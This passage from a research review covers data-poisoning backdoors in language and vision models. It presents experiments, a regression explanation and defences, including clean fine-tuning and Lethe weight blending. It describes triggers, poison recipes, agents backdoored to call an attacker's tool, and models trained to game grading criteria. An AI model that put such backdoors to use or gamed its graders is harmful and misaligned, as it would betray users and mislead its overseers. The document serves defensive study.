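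A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of the Michael lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because another copy trained on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave no German answers. Training on 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

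This could have been a peculiarity of traits that pass invisibly between copies of the same model, so they tried other kinds of poison:

| Experiment | Poisoned | Clean added | Response to trigger, poison only | Response to trigger, with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona from bird names, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
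| Digits read as 7, small classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, the poisoned answers to Michael were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean answers to other users were names from the same book that people still use. The model generalized from the obsolete names to writing like someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues say the language model that judged the responses was lenient, so the exact rates of this behavior are uncertain.

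The digit classifier experiment is the only one of these that used images, and the only one outside the ablations that trained every weight. The poison consisted of digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The table shows how often the network classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. Adding clean digits from 0 to 4 caused the large increase, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the rate to 6.2%. The network classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without the added data. So in this case the backdoor already worked, and the clean digits from 0 to 4 extended it to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

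In the most worrying experiment, which involves misalignment, the poison was a set of small tasks in which the model games the stated grading criterion under a system prompt that asks it to do so. Developers use such inoculation prompts in the hope that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the request and behave well when the request is absent. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt.

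Every training set had 970 examples. After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before any training. When only 20% of the examples (about 194) were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, that model's rate was 4.5%. The trained models' rates are the highest each run reached during training, so they are somewhat inflated, including those from the poison-only runs.

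The effect depends on the kind of clean data. In the misalignment experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the share of poison at 20% and replaced the clean examples with common public datasets:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions (CodeAlpaca) | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions (Open-Platypus) | 7.6% |
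| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 6.0% |
| None, poison only | 6.7% |

In the number experiment, the model produced no German when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. When they replaced half, the rate of German fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Unrelated clean data can therefore weaken the effect, but some of the effect remains if matching data is also present.

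Adding clean data helps the attacker only up to a point. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned the backdoor. When the poisoned share was so low that most batches contained no poisoned example, adding clean data lowered the attack's success rate.

LoRA gave no protection. Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, learned the German backdoor at every rank from 1 to 64. It also learned the backdoor with full fine-tuning, although in most of those runs the backdoor disappeared in later passes. The optimizer made a larger difference. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW, LoRA training never produced German answers to Michael. In the bird experiment, however, plain gradient descent produced the old-fashioned persona for every name.

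### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael), so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Let u be the strength of the learned link between the task and the trait, and v the strength of the link between the trigger and the trait. Poisoned examples call for u + v = 1, and clean examples of the same task call for u = 0. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimizes

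n_p(u + v − 1)² + n_c u² + a u² + c v²

The last two terms penalize moving away from the base model. A name is a small part of the input, so linking the trait to a name takes a larger weight change than linking the trait to the whole task. This makes c much larger than a.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives (a + n_c)u = cv and n_p(1 − u − v) = cv. Solving for v, and allowing for clean data that only partly resembles the poison, gives

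v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The test questions mention Michael but don't ask for number lists, so v alone determines how much of the trait appears. The table uses the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Poisoned | Clean | q | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
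| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

When the training data is all poisoned, u is 0.96. The regression has fitted the trait but linked it to number lists, so a request for a short story doesn't elicit it. Adding clean lists moves u toward zero, so only the trigger can then account for the trait.

As the amount of matching clean data grows without limit, v approaches n_p/(n_p + c). This is the summed version of the one-weight formula, in which only the number of poisons matters. Clean data had no effect in the one-weight model because that model assumed only the trigger could explain the attacker's answer.

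The regression predicts that v stays near zero without clean data, whatever the amount of poison, but Gemma learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The regression also leaves out the optimizer, which made a large difference in the experiments.

### Clean answers to triggered prompts

All of this depends on the clean data lacking the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from both kinds of example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where their rate had exceeded 90%.

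Clean examples that contain the trigger, by contrast, weaken the model's response to it. Suppose the regression includes n_t examples with the task, the trigger and a normal answer. The best value of u + v for triggered inputs then falls from 1 to n_p/(n_p + n_t), the attacker's share of the examples that contain the trigger. If half of those examples have normal answers, the response roughly halves.

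In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) worked with data that teaches both a wanted and an unwanted habit, such as answering in French and writing in capital letters. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, puts an inoculation prompt on most examples and a variety of other prompts on a small clean subset. After training, the unwanted habit was mostly absent under other prompts but still appeared under the inoculation prompt, much like a backdoor.

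To weaken it, they replaced up to half of the answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which they call backdoor dilution. They tested six pairs of habits on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the unwanted habit declined roughly in line with the share of bad answers left, and the wanted habit survived. Substantial unwanted behaviour remained even when half of the answers were clean. Because they replaced bad answers instead of adding clean ones, the number of bad examples fell along with their share, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

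The regression suggests that the conflicting results could be explained by the attacker's share of the examples that contain the trigger. In the Llama experiment, only poisoned examples contained the Latin phrase, so that share was 100% no matter how many harmless instructions the dataset included. Phantom transfer in its basic form has no trigger, so the relevant share is the attacker's share of the whole dataset.

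### A defender who doesn't know the trigger

Dymkiewicz and colleagues could pair the trigger with clean answers because they had written the trigger. Someone with a poisoned dataset doesn't know the trigger, so they don't know what to add. A rare phrase or a particular square of noise will almost never appear by chance in clean data, and there are far too many possible phrases and patterns to cover. Ordinary data is more likely to dilute a common trigger, such as a frequent first name or a red car.

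Clean data with patterns close to the trigger may even teach a model to respond only to the attacker's exact pattern, which would make the backdoor harder to find by testing. Dymkiewicz and colleagues saw a similar effect in another experiment. They trained the unwanted habit only on prompts that included a password, and paired the same prompts with clean answers when the password was wrong or missing. The models learned to show the habit only when given the correct password.

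Clarke and colleagues suggest standardizing anything that reveals where an example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this. Standardizing would remove triggers of that kind even if the defender didn't recognize them, but it wouldn't remove a patch inside a photo.

Defenders have a better chance against feature-matching poisons, because they can add clean examples of a real concept instead of having to find a secret pattern. A company training a model to read dashboards can't guess which warning light an attacker chose, but it can include plenty of correctly captioned photos of every light. In regression terms, these photos are clean examples with the trigger. No experiment described here tests how many photos the company would need.

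### What might differ with images

The VLM attack studies mostly add different amounts of poison to about the same amount of clean data, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rise together. *BackdoorVLM* did this when it went from 200 to 1,000 poisoned examples. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) did too, but it trained a student VLM on the student's own answers, using the probabilities that a backdoored teacher assigned to them. At low poisoning rates, the student's ASR stayed near zero throughout training. Above a threshold, it grew quickly because once the student started to refuse, it produced more refusals for the teacher to reinforce.

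Results for the patch trigger in the two OpenFlamingo studies hint that the number of poisoned examples matters for images as well. The trigger worked better at a lower poisoning rate in a much larger dataset, but the datasets also differed in other ways. Clean data may still hinder the attack. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), which poisons 1% of the training data of models that control robots from images and instructions, describes the clean examples as interfering with the backdoor and uses selective weight updates to protect it.

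Dilution may work better against weak image triggers than against text triggers. A language model can always detect a Latin phrase, but it may barely distinguish a faint patch from no patch when the image passes through a frozen encoder. Clean photos would then act partly like patched photos with correct captions, so adding more of them should weaken the model's response to the trigger. An attacker could remove this advantage by optimizing the trigger against the encoder. A direct test would keep *VL-Trojan*'s 116 patched examples and increase the clean captions from 23,000 to 230,000, with the same number of passes over the data.

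### Clean training after the poison

Clean data can also come after the poisoned data, as a separate round of training, which can work much better than mixing the two. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples and matching refusals at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions, ASR fell to nearly zero by the end of 100,000 examples. The same kind of instructions barely helped when mixed with the poisoned examples, probably because those examples kept renewing the backdoor throughout the run.

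Training against the behaviour worked much faster. The GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor switched the model's answers to German, so Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned model to answer German questions in English, using examples that did not contain the trigger. Between 50 and 100 examples reduced ASR considerably, and at least 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero. A defender who can guess which behaviour the attacker wants may therefore not need to know the trigger.

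Results on VLMs are mixed. The ImgTrojan jailbreak lost most of its effectiveness after clean fine-tuning, but the *MTAttack* backdoors in Qwen2.5-VL largely survived it.

The choice of clean data can determine whether fine-tuning activates a dormant attack. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on Llama-3.1-8B designed to activate when someone transforms the finished model. When the attacked model was instead fully fine-tuned on ordinary coding instructions, one version of the attack reached an ASR of at most 14% and then fell to zero. With fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, it reached 93% within 100 steps and stayed high. The paper doesn't identify which property of the data made the difference.

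Some attacks rely on clean fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) plants a backdoor in a vision encoder that appears only after the user trains the encoder on a new task. Fine-tuning largely erased the effects of the three other triggers the researchers tried, but not the effect of the one they had optimized for the attack. Unfreezing a suspect encoder could therefore activate a hidden backdoor.

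Chen and colleagues use the word "dilution" for something else. Their defence, Lethe, assumes that an untrustworthy company has fine-tuned a language model for a user who still has the base model and some clean data. The user trains a second copy of the base model with LoRA on about 10% of the original data, then blends the weights of the two models. In a plain average, the blended weights are

W₀ + ½Δ_b + ½Δ_c

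where W₀ is the base model, Δ_b the change made by the backdoored training and Δ_c the change made by the clean training. The blend halves the backdoored change, much as a penalty toward the base model would shrink it, while the clean copy makes up for some of the lost task learning. (Lethe's default is a spherical version of this average.) It also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

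The next table compares Lethe with ordinary clean fine-tuning when the task is classifying tweets by emotion. CBA is a poisoning attack whose trigger is several words scattered through the prompt. BadEdit changes a few weights directly, and LWP plants the backdoor in the model's early layers.

| Attack and model | ASR before | ASR, clean fine-tuning | ASR, Lethe | Accuracy, clean fine-tuning | Accuracy, Lethe |
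|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 22.6% | 3.6% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| CBA, Llama-2 | 100% | 100% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| CBA, DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 96.2% | 1.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| BadEdit, Llama-2 | 100% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 94.4% | 84.3% |
| LWP, Llama-2 | 76.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 92.7% |

Clean fine-tuning did not weaken CBA on Llama-2, while Lethe nearly removed it without reducing accuracy. Against BadEdit, ordinary fine-tuning was almost as effective as Lethe and left the model ten points more accurate. When an attacker expected the blending and subtracted a clean model from the backdoored one in advance, the attack still succeeded only 15.3% of the time on Llama-2. Chen and colleagues tested only text models and left images to future work.

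Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at tasks, can strengthen a backdoor even when the tasks are clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two text agents, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to call an attacker-controlled tool. ASR was between 0% and 0.2% after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on clean tasks, it was between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and between 13% and 30% on a separate test.

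The attacker had set up the tool to return correct answers. Models rarely called it but scored better when they did, so training reinforced the calls. This reinforcement requires a backdoor that helps with the task. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), which plants a backdoor in a coding agent, reinforcement learning repaired the damage poisoning had done to ordinary coding performance but left the attack's success essentially unchanged.

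The attacker's tool could also teach the models preferences, for instance for a brand, through the answers it gave during training. These preferences remained when the models no longer called the tool. Zhang tried using language models to audit for the problem, but only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real.
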